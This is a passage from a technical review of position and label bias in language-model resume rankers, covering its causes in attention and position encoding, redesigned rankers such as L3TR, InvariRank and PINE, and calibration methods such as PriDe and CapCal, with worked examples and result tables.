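*FairFund-Bench* (2026), which tests how models distribute money among claimants, uses such squares to balance race and personal circumstances against list position and against each other. A square for 15 resumes takes 15 prompts per list, as many as one run of Du and Liu's position test. If letters were randomly reassigned to the square for each of 100 lists, every combination of letter and place would occur about seven times on a matched resume.

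Five runs would bring this to about 33, still few for judging a single combination. But the 15 alphabetical combinations together would have about 500 observations to compare with roughly 7,000 from the other 210. All the labels could be capitals, so the match would no longer stand out. The labels of the other resumes would change from prompt to prompt, which Du and Liu wanted to avoid, but the balance would keep those changes from consistently favouring one letter or place.

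Such a design is also more precise than shuffling everything at random. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) explains that when presentation order affects a model's ratings, balanced designs remove variation that complete randomisation leaves in the comparison. Even so, a small balanced sample can miss some interactions. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of political bias, warns of this limit in its own design, which reverses answer keys and the order of answer labels independently but samples only 300 of the many possible combinations of prompt features for each test condition.

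A useful test for L3TR-minus would compare lists with all the letters in order to lists in which the match is still labeled D and placed fourth but the other letters are scrambled. If D kept its advantage in the scrambled lists, the model would have linked that letter with fourth place. If the advantage disappeared, the model would depend on the whole sequence being in order.

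## Where the biases come from, and models changed to remove them

L3TR-minus and L3TR share a base model and training data, but only L3TR-minus ranks a resume very differently when its place or letter changes. The difference must come from the three things Du and Liu changed in L3TR, each to address a suspected cause of the biases: which tokens can exchange information, how positions are numbered, and how labels are assigned in the training lists.

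### How order gets into the calculation

Almost all large language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates the model's internal representation of every token with information from other tokens. This attention is usually causal, meaning that a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Without this restriction, a model learning to predict the next token would already have access to that token.

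The sales manager's resume comes last in the list of four candidates, so the model can use the other three as context when processing it. The model processes the first resume without any of the others. If the recruiter reverses the list, the manager's resume comes first and loses that context, so the model represents the same text differently. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) traces position bias to causal attention, which it describes as a network of one-way links.

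The effect can build up from layer to layer. Suppose a prompt has three tokens, and each attends equally to itself and any tokens before it. After one layer, the third token draws a third of its information from each token. But the second token now also contains information from the first, so after two layers the third token draws 61% from the first, 28% from the second and 11% from itself. After three layers the shares are 79%, 18% and 4%.

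Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved a general version of this. If *P*<sub>*t*</sub>(*j*) is the share of a token's information that comes from position *j* at layer *t*, then for every position after the first,

$$P_t(j)\le C\,\bigl(1-(j-1)\varepsilon\bigr)^t$$

where *C* and ε are constants between 0 and 1. The limit shrinks with every layer, and it shrinks faster for later positions.

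The proof covers simplified networks made only of attention layers, each with a single attention calculation. It describes what happens as the number of layers grows without limit. Real models are evidently far from that limit, because a model that used only the first token could not answer anything. The first token in a hiring prompt also belongs to the instructions, not a resume. The theorem shows that causal attention can favour early text regardless of its content, but not how much this helps the first applicant.

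Position numbers are the other way in which order enters the calculation. Most current models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates the vectors for each token by an angle proportional to its position. If *q* and *k* are the vectors that two tokens at positions *m* and *n* use to find each other, and *R* is the rotation, the strength of the link depends on

$$(R_mq)^\top(R_nk)=q^\top R_{n-m}k$$

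so only the distance between the tokens matters. Links tend to weaken as that distance grows. In an average HRT list, the first resume directly follows the job posting, while about 17,000 tokens separate the posting from the fifteenth. Du and Liu argue that this weakens the connection between the posting and the later resumes. Their derivation shows only that an upper limit on the strength of the link falls with distance, and the actual strength could stay well below that limit at every distance. The weakening is therefore a plausible explanation of the bias in their models but not a demonstrated one.

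In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that order can affect a transformer's output only through causal attention and position encoding, because its other operations treat each token the same way wherever it stands. To separate the two effects, they gave 20 documents, one of which contained the answer to a question, to Llama 3 8B and compared its normal performance with its performance when attention between documents was blocked. Causal attention generally favoured documents near the start of the list, and RoPE, the model's position encoding, favoured those near the end.

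Two opposite pulls could produce a curve high at both ends, like the one for GLM-4-Plus. Wu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their theory and reproduced known position biases in small controlled experiments. Nobody has checked whether this happens inside GLM-4-Plus, whose weights are not public.

But models with the same architecture can favor opposite ends of a list. Wang and colleagues also had models pick the better of two answers. Qwen1.5-4B was right 76.6% of the time when the better answer came second and 29.5% when it came first. The 110-billion-parameter model in the same family was right 75.7% of the time when the better answer came second and 87.2% when it came first. Both use causal attention and RoPE, so the direction of the bias must depend on what each model learned or on its size. This may also be why hiring studies disagree about which place in a list is best for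 a candidate.

### Uneven training lists

A model trained to rank on lists with the good items near the top may learn to expect good items there. In *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found this imbalance in a widely used training set for ranking search results. In its 40,000 lists, which GPT-4 had ranked, passages placed early in the input were much more likely to be relevant.

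They then trained a 7-billion-parameter ranker on differently arranged versions of the lists. The table gives its average NDCG@10 on ten search datasets, with the passages in the order a search engine returned them and in shuffled order.

| Arrangement of the training lists | Search engine's order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| As collected | 50.2 | 40.3 |
| Randomly shuffled | 51.6 | 49.8 |
| Balanced rotation | 51.9 | 51.9 |

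For the balanced rotation, the researchers shuffled each list, cut it into groups and rotated the groups. With 20 passages in four groups, for example, this gives four lists in which every passage appears once in each quarter. The rearranged data contains several versions of each list, so the ranker may also have benefited from more training. But a fall of almost ten points without rearrangement, and no fall with the rotation, is good evidence that uneven training lists cause much of the bias in fine-tuned rankers. This is weaker evidence about general-purpose models, which mostly learn from ordinary text.

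Qiao and colleagues' finished ranker, DebiasFirst, also corrects for the imbalance in the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. They had the first-token ranker FIRST rank 3,000 lists in ten shuffled orders each, and counted how often it moved a passage from input place *i* to output rank *r*. This frequency is the propensity, ω<sub>*i,r*</sub>. When DebiasFirst learns that one passage should rank above another, the pair's weight in the loss is multiplied by

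$$\frac{1}{\omega_{i,r}\,\omega_{j,s}}$$

where *i* and *j* are the two input places and *r* and *s* the correct ranks. If FIRST moved passages to the top from place 1 four times as often as from place 20, an example of the rarer move would count four times as much, other things being equal.

DebiasFirst scored 52.4 with passages in the search engine's order and 52.0 with them shuffled. Reweighting without the balanced rotation scored 52.5 and 51.9, so on these averages the two corrections together are barely better than either alone. When one relevant passage was moved through 20 positions, DebiasFirst's accuracy stayed nearly level, but it was lower than FIRST's when the passage was in any of the first four. An employer whose lists already put strong applicants first would lose some accuracy on those applicants.

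Software can add another order effect after the model has answered. When a generated ranking leaves out some items, software commonly appends them in their input order. Qiao and colleagues note that this carries the original order into the result.

### Why a model might prefer a letter

The causes of token bias are less clear. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) tested the frequency explanation, that models favour common labels, with pairs of label words in classification tasks. In 14 cases, one word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other, but models favoured the more common word in only seven, the rate expected by chance. The preference appeared even when the prompt contained no examples. In two of the models, the gap between the labels appeared only in the final layers. These labels were words, not letters attached to resumes, but the result is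 further evidence against the frequency explanation.

A preference for some tokens can exist before training. In *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), researchers ran text through transformers with random weights. The most favoured token came out 58.5 times as often as it would by chance, and the imbalance grew with the size of the model and the length of the input. If part of this imbalance persists through training, it could help explain why models trained on the same data do not favour the same letter. No study has traced such a preference from random weights to a trained model's choice among A, B, C and D.

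Fine-tuning can also teach a model to connect letters with places. L3TR-minus does best with A in first place and D in fourth, which Du and Liu describe as a false association between label and position. Its training lists had four resumes labeled in order, so A was always first and D always fourth. This cannot explain the model's preference for G in seventh place, because no training list had a seventh resume. The model may have learned something about alphabetical order before fine-tuning.

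### Blocking attention between resumes

L3TR addresses attention, distance and labels, the three suspected sources of bias. Its block attention prevents the ordinary tokens of one resume from attending to those of another, which also saves computation. For fifteen average HRT resumes, causal attention would have to consider about 166 million pairs of tokens, of which only about 11 million have both tokens in the same resume.

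If the resumes were completely separated, the model could not compare candidates as it reads them, so the first ten tokens of each resume can draw on the whole prompt. One of these is an extra token that starts as the average of the resume's token representations and changes during training. The others include the resume's label. Du and Liu intend the ten tokens to summarise each resume and let the model compare candidates.

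L3TR also restarts the position numbers for each resume. If the instructions and job posting take up 400 tokens, every resume begins at position 401, so the fifteenth resume is numbered as close to the posting as the first.

Finally, Du and Liu randomize the training labels. L3TR trains on lists of four candidates, because longer lists need more memory, but it has to rank 15. For each training list, they draw four labels at random from a larger pool instead of always using A to D. The model therefore learns to use letters such as K and O, and no letter marks a good candidate or a particular place in the list more often than another.

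To measure each change's effect, the researchers trained versions of L3TR that each left out one. The table shows accuracy on lists of 15 candidates before any correction of the scores.

| Version | HRT, R@1 | HRT, MRR | JobRec, MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| L3TR | 0.7953 | 0.8377 | 0.9167 |
| Without random labels | 0.7721 | 0.8195 | 0.9017 |
| Without restarted positions | 0.7640 | 0.8177 | 0.9065 |
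| Without blocked attention | 0.5248 | 0.6260 | 0.8232 |
| L3TR-minus (none of the three) | 0.7046 | 0.7682 | 0.8812 |

Without blocked attention, the MRR on HRT is 0.6260, far below the 0.7682 of L3TR-minus, which has none of the changes. The other two changes therefore make the ranking worse on their own, probably because of the restarted numbering. It gives the opening words of all 15 resumes the same position, and if tokens can still attend to those in other resumes, the model may mix up which words belong to which applicant.

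The experiment supports the conclusion that restarted positions need blocked attention to work. Du and Liu go further and call block attention the most critical part, because removing it causes the largest loss. The three separate losses on HRT add up to 0.25, but all the changes together gain only 0.07 over L3TR-minus, so the losses don't measure each part's share of the improvement. Testing a version with blocked attention alone would show how much it achieves by itself.

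The ablation also measures accuracy rather than bias. L3TR's rankings barely change when the match moves to a different place in the list, but Du and Liu don't report this test for the partial versions, so it is unclear which change makes the rankings stable.

Training on longer lists does not seem to make up for leaving out the redesign. When the lists grew from three resumes to six, L3TR's MRR rose from 0.8250 to 0.8451, while L3TR-minus's fell from 0.7629 to 0.7570.

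### How much comparison between candidates is worth

Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *One Pass, Any Order*, blocked attention between candidates completely. Their ranker, InvariRank, recommends films and books. Each item can draw only on the instructions, the user's history and its own text, and every item's position numbers start at the same point. In an ordinary model, an item's score depends on the history *H*, the item *c<sub>i</sub>*, all the items before it and its position *p<sub>i</sub>*. In InvariRank, the last two drop out:

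$$s_i=f(H,c_i,c_{<i},p_i)\quad\longrightarrow\quad s_i=g(H,c_i)$$

InvariRank also scores items without ID tokens. An item's score is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the item's own tokens in the input. This removes token bias along with position bias, and the model doesn't have to generate any text.

The researchers compared InvariRank with the same base models after ordinary fine-tuning on lists of 25. They measured stability with Kendall's τ, the share of item pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a τ of 1.

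| Base model and dataset | NDCG@10, ordinary | NDCG@10, InvariRank | τ, ordinary | τ, InvariRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, films | 0.849 | 0.817 | 0.886 | 0.988 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, books | 0.411 | 0.387 | 0.776 | 0.983 |
| Mistral 7B, films | 0.870 | 0.852 | 0.877 | 0.994 |
| Mistral 7B, books | 0.462 | 0.417 | 0.741 | 0.985 |

When the models ranked books, reordering the list reversed about 13% of pairs in the ordinary Mistral ranker's output and less than 1% in InvariRank's. InvariRank's design means that reordering should reverse no pairs (τ = 1). Rounding in the computation can swap items with almost equal scores, which may explain the few reversals. InvariRank also lost accuracy in all four comparisons.

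The L3TR ablation did not measure stability, but Bito and colleagues did measure it for partial versions of InvariRank. On films with Llama, blocked attention alone raised τ to 0.919, and adding shared positions raised it to 0.988. Shared positions alone gave a τ of only 0.539 and cut NDCG@5 from 0.726 to 0.247, much as L3TR collapsed without blocked attention. In this ranker at least, blocked attention provides most of the stability, and shared positions remove most of the remaining instability.

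Bito and colleagues name the loss of comparison between candidates as InvariRank's main limitation. Testing L3TR without the special tokens that link resumes suggests how much this loss matters in hiring. On HRT, L3TR's MRR was 0.8159 with no special tokens, 0.8211 with one per resume, 0.8377 with ten and 0.8310 with 15, so linking the resumes raised MRR by about 0.02 at best. Without the link, L3TR still kept about two thirds of its advantage over L3TR-minus and roughly matched the pointwise ranker TALLRec.

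Comparing candidates may help more when they are more similar than the random competitors in HRT. The choice between two experienced sales managers, for example, may depend on details that matter only when the two are compared. But comparison also lets one applicant's resume change another's score, so a model that compares candidates can't make each score fully independent of the other applicants.

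### Changing attention without retraining

Wang and colleagues developed position-invariant inference (PINE), a method that needs no training and still lets the model compare documents. Each document can attend to every other, whatever their order in the prompt. Attention within each document stays causal because word order matters there.

The documents still need position numbers, and PINE derives these from their content. While the model processes the sales manager's resume, it treats that resume as the last in the list. It calculates the attention from that resume's tokens to each of the other three resumes, ignoring position and adjusting for length. The resume that receives the most attention gets the nearest position, and the one that receives the least gets the farthest. The model repeats this for every resume in every layer, so a resume's position can change depending on which resume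 the model is processing.

None of these steps uses the input order. Wang and colleagues prove that if the representations entering a layer do not depend on the order of the documents, the representations leaving it do not either. The first layer starts from the words alone, so the final answer cannot depend on the order.

When Llama 3 70B judged pairs of answers to reasoning problems, PINE raised its accuracy from 78.9% to 87.6%. The gain over all types of questions was only 1.4 points, and one of the models did slightly worse. The benefit is less certain with longer lists. In question answering, the same model with PINE scored 1.2 points above its average for shuffled documents when given ten documents, but 2.0 points below it when given 20. The researchers suspect that the calculated order of importance becomes less reliable as documents are added, which would be a concern for a list of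 15 long resumes.

PINE is also slow. It took about twice as long as normal processing with two answers and about eight times as long with 20 documents, though the researchers had not optimised the code.

Blocking attention between documents, as InvariRank does, worked badly on the reasoning problems. Llama 3 8B scored 65.3% normally, 73.4% with PINE and 56.5% with a method that blocked attention between documents and gave them all the same positions. Blocking probably works better for L3TR and InvariRank because those rankers were trained with it, while Llama had never encountered this arrangement.

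### Labels, guarantees and access

PINE's guarantee holds only if each resume keeps its label when it moves in the list, and in an ordinary hiring prompt it doesn't. To benefit fully, an employer would have to assign labels independently of list order, and even then a label could help or hurt the applicant who receives it.

| | L3TR | DebiasFirst | InvariRank | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
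| Comparison between candidates | Through ten tokens per resume | Later candidates draw on earlier ones | None | Full, in both directions |
| Input order cannot matter | Not proved | No | Yes | Yes, if labels move with the text |
| Token bias | Reduced by random labels | Not addressed | No labels to favour | Remains |
| Tested on | Resumes and job postings | Search passages | Films and books | Answer pairs, documents, molecules and mathematics |

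Only L3TR has been tested on real resumes. Applying InvariRank to hiring would be a big step, because its experiments limited the whole prompt to 4,096 tokens, enough for a job posting and three resumes of HRT's average length. InvariRank would also score each candidate by the average predictability of more than a thousand tokens of work history, and fine-tuning would have to make that score measure fit for the job.

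All four methods require access to the model's weights or internal calculations. An employer that sends resumes to a closed commercial model cannot use them. It can change only the prompt and what it does with the answer.

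## Correcting the scores with an estimate of the model's bias

An employer with access to a model's probabilities can correct its scores without changing the model. If the model gives the label A a high probability across many lists, a high score for the applicant labeled A is weak evidence that that applicant suits the job. Calibration estimates the model's prior, which is the probability it tends to give a label and its position regardless of the resume, and divides each score by that prior.

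Du and Liu apply calibration to first-token scores. Their formula closely resembles the one in PriDe, a correction that Zheng and colleagues developed for multiple-choice questions, but their way of estimating the prior takes less computation and needs stronger assumptions.

### The assumptions behind the division

The method starts by assuming that an observed score is a product of two parts. If the label *d<sub>i</sub>* stands for the resume *c<sub>i</sub>* in the list *C* for a posting *g*, then

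$$P_{\mathrm{obs}}(d_i\mid g,C)=P_{\mathrm{prior}}(d_i\mid g)\,P_{\mathrm{true}}(c_i\mid g,C)$$

The true preference is the average score the resume would get over every order of the list and every assignment of labels. Calibration estimates this average, which would take too much computation to obtain directly for 15 candidates. Du and Liu call the product the conditional independence assumption, because the label and the resume contribute separately. If the model favours A over C by a factor of 15, the same factor applies to any two resumes with those labels.

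The prior cannot depend on what the resumes contain. The argument for this is that labels are arbitrary, so nothing would lead a model to associate one of them with a particular kind of resume. The prior does include position bias. When the resumes are in alphabetical order and the labels are in sequence, one number for each place in the list covers both position bias and token bias, so they don't need to be separated. The estimate is valid only for that layout and list length.

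The next assumption is that an average over sample lists recovers the prior:

$$\hat P(d_i)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(g,C)\in T}P_{\mathrm{obs}}(d_i\mid g,C)$$

If strong and weak candidates are spread evenly over the 15 places, the true preference averages 1/15 at each place, and the average score is the prior times 1/15. The factor of 1/15 is the same for every label, so it does not affect the ranking. This step also replaces the prior for each posting with a single prior for all of them.

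Finally, dividing the observed score by the estimate should leave the true preference, apart from a constant:

$$\text{corrected score}(c_i)=\frac{P_{\mathrm{obs}}(d_i\mid g,C)}{\hat P(d_i)}$$

A corrected score of 1 means that the model gave the label the same probability in this list as it usually does, and a score of 2 means that it gave the label twice as much.

Du and Liu estimate the prior from 100 lists built from the same matched pairs as their bias tests. The calculation doesn't use the recruiters' approvals, so an employer could run it on old lists without knowing who was hired. At the average lengths in HRT, the 100 prompts contain about 1.9 million tokens of postings and resumes. Once the prior is estimated, the correction needs no further calls to the model.

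### What the division does to a ranking

The table gives the estimated priors for lists of 15. A model with no preference among labels or places would give each label a prior of about 0.067.

| Label | ChatGLM3-6B, untuned | L3TR-minus | L3TR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4739 | 0.0826 | 0.0563 |
| B | 0.0424 | 0.0915 | 0.0842 |
| C | 0.0309 | 0.1451 | 0.0770 |
| D | 0.2786 | 0.0867 | 0.0636 |
| E | 0.0204 | 0.1120 | 0.0829 |
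| F | 0.0243 | 0.0241 | 0.0654 |
| G | 0.0129 | 0.0618 | 0.0621 |
| H | 0.0029 | 0.0750 | 0.0728 |
| I | 0.0004 | 0.0473 | 0.0608 |
| J | 0.0047 | 0.0256 | 0.0634 |
| K | 0.0014 | 0.0632 | 0.0853 |
| L | 0.0615 | 0.0517 | 0.0532 |
| M | 0.0059 | 0.0380 | 0.0580 |
| N | 0.0189 | 0.0183 | 0.0392 |
| O | 0.0211 | 0.0770 | 0.0756 |

The untuned model gives the letters A and D together three quarters of the probability, and it gives A more than a thousand times as much as the letter I. It gives very little to D's neighbours, C and E. That looks more like a preference for certain letters than a gradual preference for early places, though these averages cannot distinguish the two.

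Suppose this model reads a new list and gives A 0.50, B 0.05, C 0.10 and D 0.25, with the remaining 0.10 spread over the other 11 labels.

| Label | Observed score | Prior | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.4739 | 1.06 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.0424 | 1.18 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.0309 | 3.24 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.2786 | 0.90 |

The correction changes the order of these four from A, D, C, B to C, B, A, D. C overtakes A because C's probability is more than three times its average across lists, while A's probability of 0.50 is close to its average. D drops to last place because its probability is slightly below its average.

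Division is much less reliable for labels with a tiny prior. If the model gives label I a probability of 0.002 in this list, the corrected score is 0.002/0.0004, or 5, and the ninth applicant ranks above C. That probability is only 0.0016 above I's usual one, and the same increase would add only about 0.003 to A's corrected score. In an extreme case, if the model gave A 0.90 and I 0.0008, the correction would still rank I first, with a score of 2.0 to A's 1.9.

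That ranking would be right if every assumption held and the prior were exact, but such a small prior is hard to estimate. A single list in which the letter I received 0.04 would account for its entire average over 100 lists. H, I, J and K all have priors below 0.005, so the correction is most erratic for applicants in the eighth to eleventh places. Setting a minimum value for the prior would limit these swings but leave some of the bias against those places uncorrected.

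### Results on resumes

On HRT, calibration helped L3TR-minus far more than the other two rankers.

| Ranker | R@1 before | R@1 after | MRR before | MRR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B, untuned | 0.0792 | 0.0859 | 0.2276 | 0.2303 |
| L3TR-minus | 0.7046 | 0.7756 | 0.7682 | 0.8245 |
| L3TR | 0.7953 | 0.8027 | 0.8377 | 0.8422 |

The correction closes about four fifths of the MRR gap between L3TR-minus and the uncorrected L3TR. It also raises L3TR-minus slightly above TALLRec, the fine-tuned pointwise ranker. An employer that has already fine-tuned a ranker in the ordinary way could therefore get most of the redesigned ranker's accuracy without retraining.

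Du and Liu give no margins of error, so the gains of 0.0027 for the untuned model and 0.0045 for L3TR may be chance. They also report only the accuracy of the corrected rankings, with no position sweep of the corrected scores, so it is unclear how much the rankings still depend on the order of the list.

The untuned model gained the least from the correction, although its prior is by far the most uneven, and it still ranks lists hardly better than chance. Dividing by the prior helps only if the scores also reflect a judgement of the resumes. If a list's scores are little more than the prior, division leaves every applicant with a score of about 1, and small random differences decide the order. This model can judge single resumes, but its first-token scores for a list reflect hardly any of that judgement.

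Correction might still make such a ranker less unfair, because it would no longer favour the same list positions for every vacancy. Average MRR cannot measure this change.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, found a similar pattern with another bias, a preference for elaborately worded answers. They had models compare answers in pairs and measured what share of the truly best answers the resulting ranking put at the top. Correcting for the bias raised this share by 0.20 to 0.32 for five judges that were competent but biased. It made no difference for leading models, which didn't have the bias. L3TR-minus resembles the first group, since it ranks resumes well but has a strong bias.

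### When the prior depends on the resumes

Yin and colleagues found that the favoured position changes with the quality of the resumes, which conflicts with the assumption that content does not affect the prior. Suppose a model gives the first of two candidates a probability of 80% when both are equally strong, and 20% when both are equally weak. Over an equal mix of such lists, each position averages 50%, so dividing by the average changes nothing, even though every ranking is biased.

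The correction can also make the bias worse. If the sample contained only strong candidates, the estimated prior would be 0.80 for first place and 0.20 for second. For two equally weak candidates with scores of 0.20 and 0.80, dividing by that prior would give 0.25 and 4. The second candidate's score would go from 4 times the first's to 16 times.

*DIAL* (2026), which describes a way to correct models that judge pairs of answers, cites evidence that sensitivity to order varies with the model, task and difficulty. A prior estimated on vacancies with one obvious match may therefore not suit a shortlist of similar applicants.

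However, there is some support for a stable component. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examined models that grade texts by choosing a score from a rubric. It split each choice into the effect of the text's content, a general preference for certain scores and a preference for certain positions in the rubric. These parts add up on a logarithmic scale, which is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, as Du and Liu do. Including the position term significantly improved the fit in 23 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. Models can thus have a position preference that persists across texts, but this test does not show that it is equally strong for every text.

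### When good candidates share a place

Averaging over lists in one fixed order, however many there are, also cannot show whether the model favours the first place or better candidates tend to come first in the sample. If the prior for A were twice as large and the true preference for every resume labelled A were half as large, their product would be the same, and so would every observed score.

Xu and colleagues prove a similar result for pairwise comparisons. Comparisons alone cannot separate an answer's real quality from the model's bias toward a fixed feature of the answer, such as elaborate wording. An experimenter can separate the effect of position, however, by showing the same pair in both orders. But each resume in Du and Liu's sample appears in only one position, so they have to assume that quality and position are unrelated.

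For names in alphabetical order, that assumption is reasonable on average. But unless the 100 matches are balanced across the places, chance will spread them unevenly, as it does shuffled letters. An accurate ranker gives most matches a high score, so a place with more matches gets a higher average score even if the ranker has no bias.

If an unbiased ranker gives the match an average score of 0.5 and divides the rest equally, chance placement of the matches alone produces a standard deviation of about 0.012 between places, about the same as for the L3TR values in the table above. L3TR's "prior" may therefore reflect little more than where the matches happened to fall, which could be why correcting for it made so little difference. For L3TR-minus, the standard deviation is 0.034, too large for chance placement to be the main cause.

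Even for L3TR-minus, the estimates don't fit the other tests well. Du and Liu attribute its success with matches in first place to a bias toward the letter A, but B, C, D and E all have higher priors than A. This may be because few of the sample matches came first alphabetically. The 100 matches also come from the training data, so the fine-tuned rankers may score them more confidently than new matches. That would make the averages depend even more on where the matches fell.

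A larger sample reduces chance errors, but it doesn't remove a real link between applicants' places in the list and their quality. Suppose an employer lists applicants by application date, and the best applicant comes first in 40% of the sample lists. An unbiased ranker that gives the best applicant a score of 0.5 would give label A an average of about 0.22 and every other label about 0.056. The correction would divide the first applicant's score by four times as much as anyone else's, creating a bias against people who apply early. Software that puts promising candidates first causes the same problem, as discussed in the section on sorting the resumes before the model reads them.

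In Xu and colleagues' experiments on wording, correcting the scores helped less as quality and the biasing feature became more closely correlated. The correlation at which correction became harmful ranged from 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the set-up.

Shuffling the sample lists before estimating the prior would break any such link without requiring extra model runs. The labels would still run from A to O down each shuffled list, so the estimate would fit the layout the employer uses. Qiao and colleagues shuffled their lists when they estimated how their ranker moved passages from each input position, but they used the result for training, not to correct scores.

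### PriDe: rotating the options

PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation", goes further than a shuffle and shows each sample question in several orders. For a question with four options, the letters stay in place while the options rotate, so every option appears once under every letter. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and run each one in all its rotated orders.
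2. Calculate a prior for each of these questions, and answer them by averaging each option's probability over the orders.
3. Average the priors of these questions into one overall prior.
4. Run every other question once and divide its letter probabilities by the overall prior.

Zheng and colleagues calculate a question's prior from the logarithms of the probabilities. With *N* options, and with *x*<sub>*r*</sub> as the prompt in rotation *r*,

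$$P_{\mathrm{prior}}(d_i)\propto\exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N}\log P_{\mathrm{obs}}(d_i\mid x_r)\right)$$

Taking logarithms turns the product of prior and true preference into a sum. Over the full set of rotations, each letter stands for each option once, so the options contribute the same total to every letter. Only the prior differs between the letters, and the method rescales its values to add up to 1. It works without the right answers and does not assume that they are spread evenly.

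Using logarithms also avoids a problem with plain averages. The scores in a list must add up to 1, but the products of a prior and a true preference generally don't, so an exact formula needs a scaling factor for each list. Zheng and colleagues include this factor, but Du and Liu omit it. The factor doesn't affect the ranking within one list, but it does affect a plain average over several lists.

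Suppose a model's prior is 0.80 for A and 0.20 for B, and its true preference between two resumes is 0.90 to 0.10. After rescaling, A scores 0.97 when it labels the stronger resume and 0.31 when it labels the weaker one. The plain average for A is 0.64, below the prior of 0.80, which PriDe's formula recovers exactly. If the next two candidates are equally good, their scores are 0.80 and 0.20. Dividing by the true prior makes them equal, but dividing by the plain averages, 0.64 and 0.36, leaves the first ahead by 1.25 to 0.56.

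On multiple-choice tests, PriDe removed about half of the imbalance between letters. Using 5% of the questions to estimate the bias, it lowered the standard deviation of recall between letters, averaged over 20 models, from 10.9 to 5.3 points on ARC-Challenge and from 13.2 to 6.3 on CommonsenseQA. Accuracy rose by 1.3 and 1.7 points, respectively. The correction mostly changed low-confidence answers, usually replacing the model's first choice with its second.

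PriDe did not help every model. It increased Llama-2-70B's imbalance, which was small to begin with, from 4.1 to 5.7 points on MMLU and from 2.3 to 5.2 on ARC-Challenge. A prior averaged over a few questions can therefore increase the imbalance when a model's real bias is small.

PriDe adds little computation when there are few options. Each sample question with four options needs three extra runs, so sampling 5% of the questions adds 15% to the total number of runs. With 15 resumes, each sample list needs 14 extra runs, so sampling 5% of the lists would add 70%. Estimating the prior from 100 lists of average HRT length would take 1,500 prompts and about 28 million tokens, 15 times as much as Du and Liu's estimate. A smaller sample may be enough, because Zheng and colleagues obtained similar priors from 2% and 20% of the questions.

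An employer could also reuse the prior for other vacancies. Priors from one subject area reduced the imbalance in others, though accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the areas were very different. Zheng and colleagues recommend estimating the prior again when the material changes. An employer with a prior from sales vacancies might need a new one to rank nurses.

GPT-3.5-turbo did not return probabilities, so the researchers sampled 100 answers to each prompt and used the frequencies instead. This would work poorly for a long list of resumes. If a model gave a label a probability of 0.0004, the label would have only a 4% chance of appearing in 100 answers.

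### More even errors, but unstable answers

Ok and colleagues tested PriDe on 41 open-weight models, along with a correction that divides by the average probability of each letter. The second method resembles Du and Liu's but averages over rotated questions instead of one fixed order. On questions with at least three options, moving the right answer from the best letter to the worst lowered accuracy by an average of 16.7 percentage points. PriDe cut this gap to 9.6 points, and dividing by the average cut it to 8.2. Each method raised accuracy by 0.5 points.

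Despite its theoretical weakness, the plain average thus did at least as well as PriDe. On balanced data, the exact formula seems to matter less than the assumption that one prior suits every question. However, if the resumes were in a fixed order, the plain average would not benefit from that balance.

With either correction, the share of questions whose answer changed with the order stayed almost the same, because the correction made some answers stable and others unstable. If every question had the same prior and the estimate were exact, each question's corrected answer would be the same in every order, apart from ties. This did not happen, so at least one of these conditions failed. Ok and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was an inaccurate estimate or a prior that varied from question to question.

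They also added an artificial preference of known strength to the models' letter scores, and PriDe removed most of it. Dividing by the estimated bias therefore works when the bias is a fixed factor for each letter.

If the same is true of resumes, calibration would reduce the average advantage of a favoured position but would not protect individual applicants from order effects. The changes were most common in questions where the top two options had similar probabilities, which in hiring would be the decisions between closely matched candidates.

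### CapCal: replacing the text with placeholders

*Learning from Emptiness* introduces CapCal (content-agnostic probability calibration), which needs no sample lists. It replaces the text of every candidate with a placeholder and runs the prompt again. In a hiring prompt, the job posting and the labels would remain, but each resume would read "This is a placeholder". Because the resumes are now identical, any preference the model still shows must come from the labels, their positions or the rest of the prompt.

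CapCal then subtracts the excess preference instead of dividing by it. If *n* candidates are still unranked, the corrected score of candidate *c<sub>i</sub>* is

$$S(c_i)=P(c_i\mid x)-\alpha\left(P(c_i\mid x_{\mathrm{empty}})-\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

where *x* is the normal prompt and *x*<sub>empty</sub> the one with placeholders. The weight α grows with the model's uncertainty:

$$\alpha=-\beta\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

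Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the candidate's share of the probability in the normal prompt, and β is a constant that the user sets. The sum is the entropy of the scores, which is largest when all candidates score the same and close to zero when one has nearly all the probability.

Suppose four candidates score 0.40, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.20, and the placeholders in the same positions score 0.55, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.20. With β set to 0.4, α is about 0.51, and the corrected scores are 0.25, 0.15, 0.38 and 0.23. The third candidate now ranks above the first. If the model had given the first candidate 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, α would be only 0.07, and the first would stay far ahead.

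Subtraction avoids the problem with tiny priors. A label that the model almost never chooses gains at most α/*n*, so a minor fluctuation cannot multiply its score by five. The correction is also specific to each job posting, whereas Du and Liu use one prior for all postings.

CapCal writes out the full ranking and repeats the calculation for each place, using only the candidates it has not yet ranked. This prevents repeated and missing labels. A label can have more than one token, because the method multiplies the probabilities of its tokens and of the closing bracket that follows.

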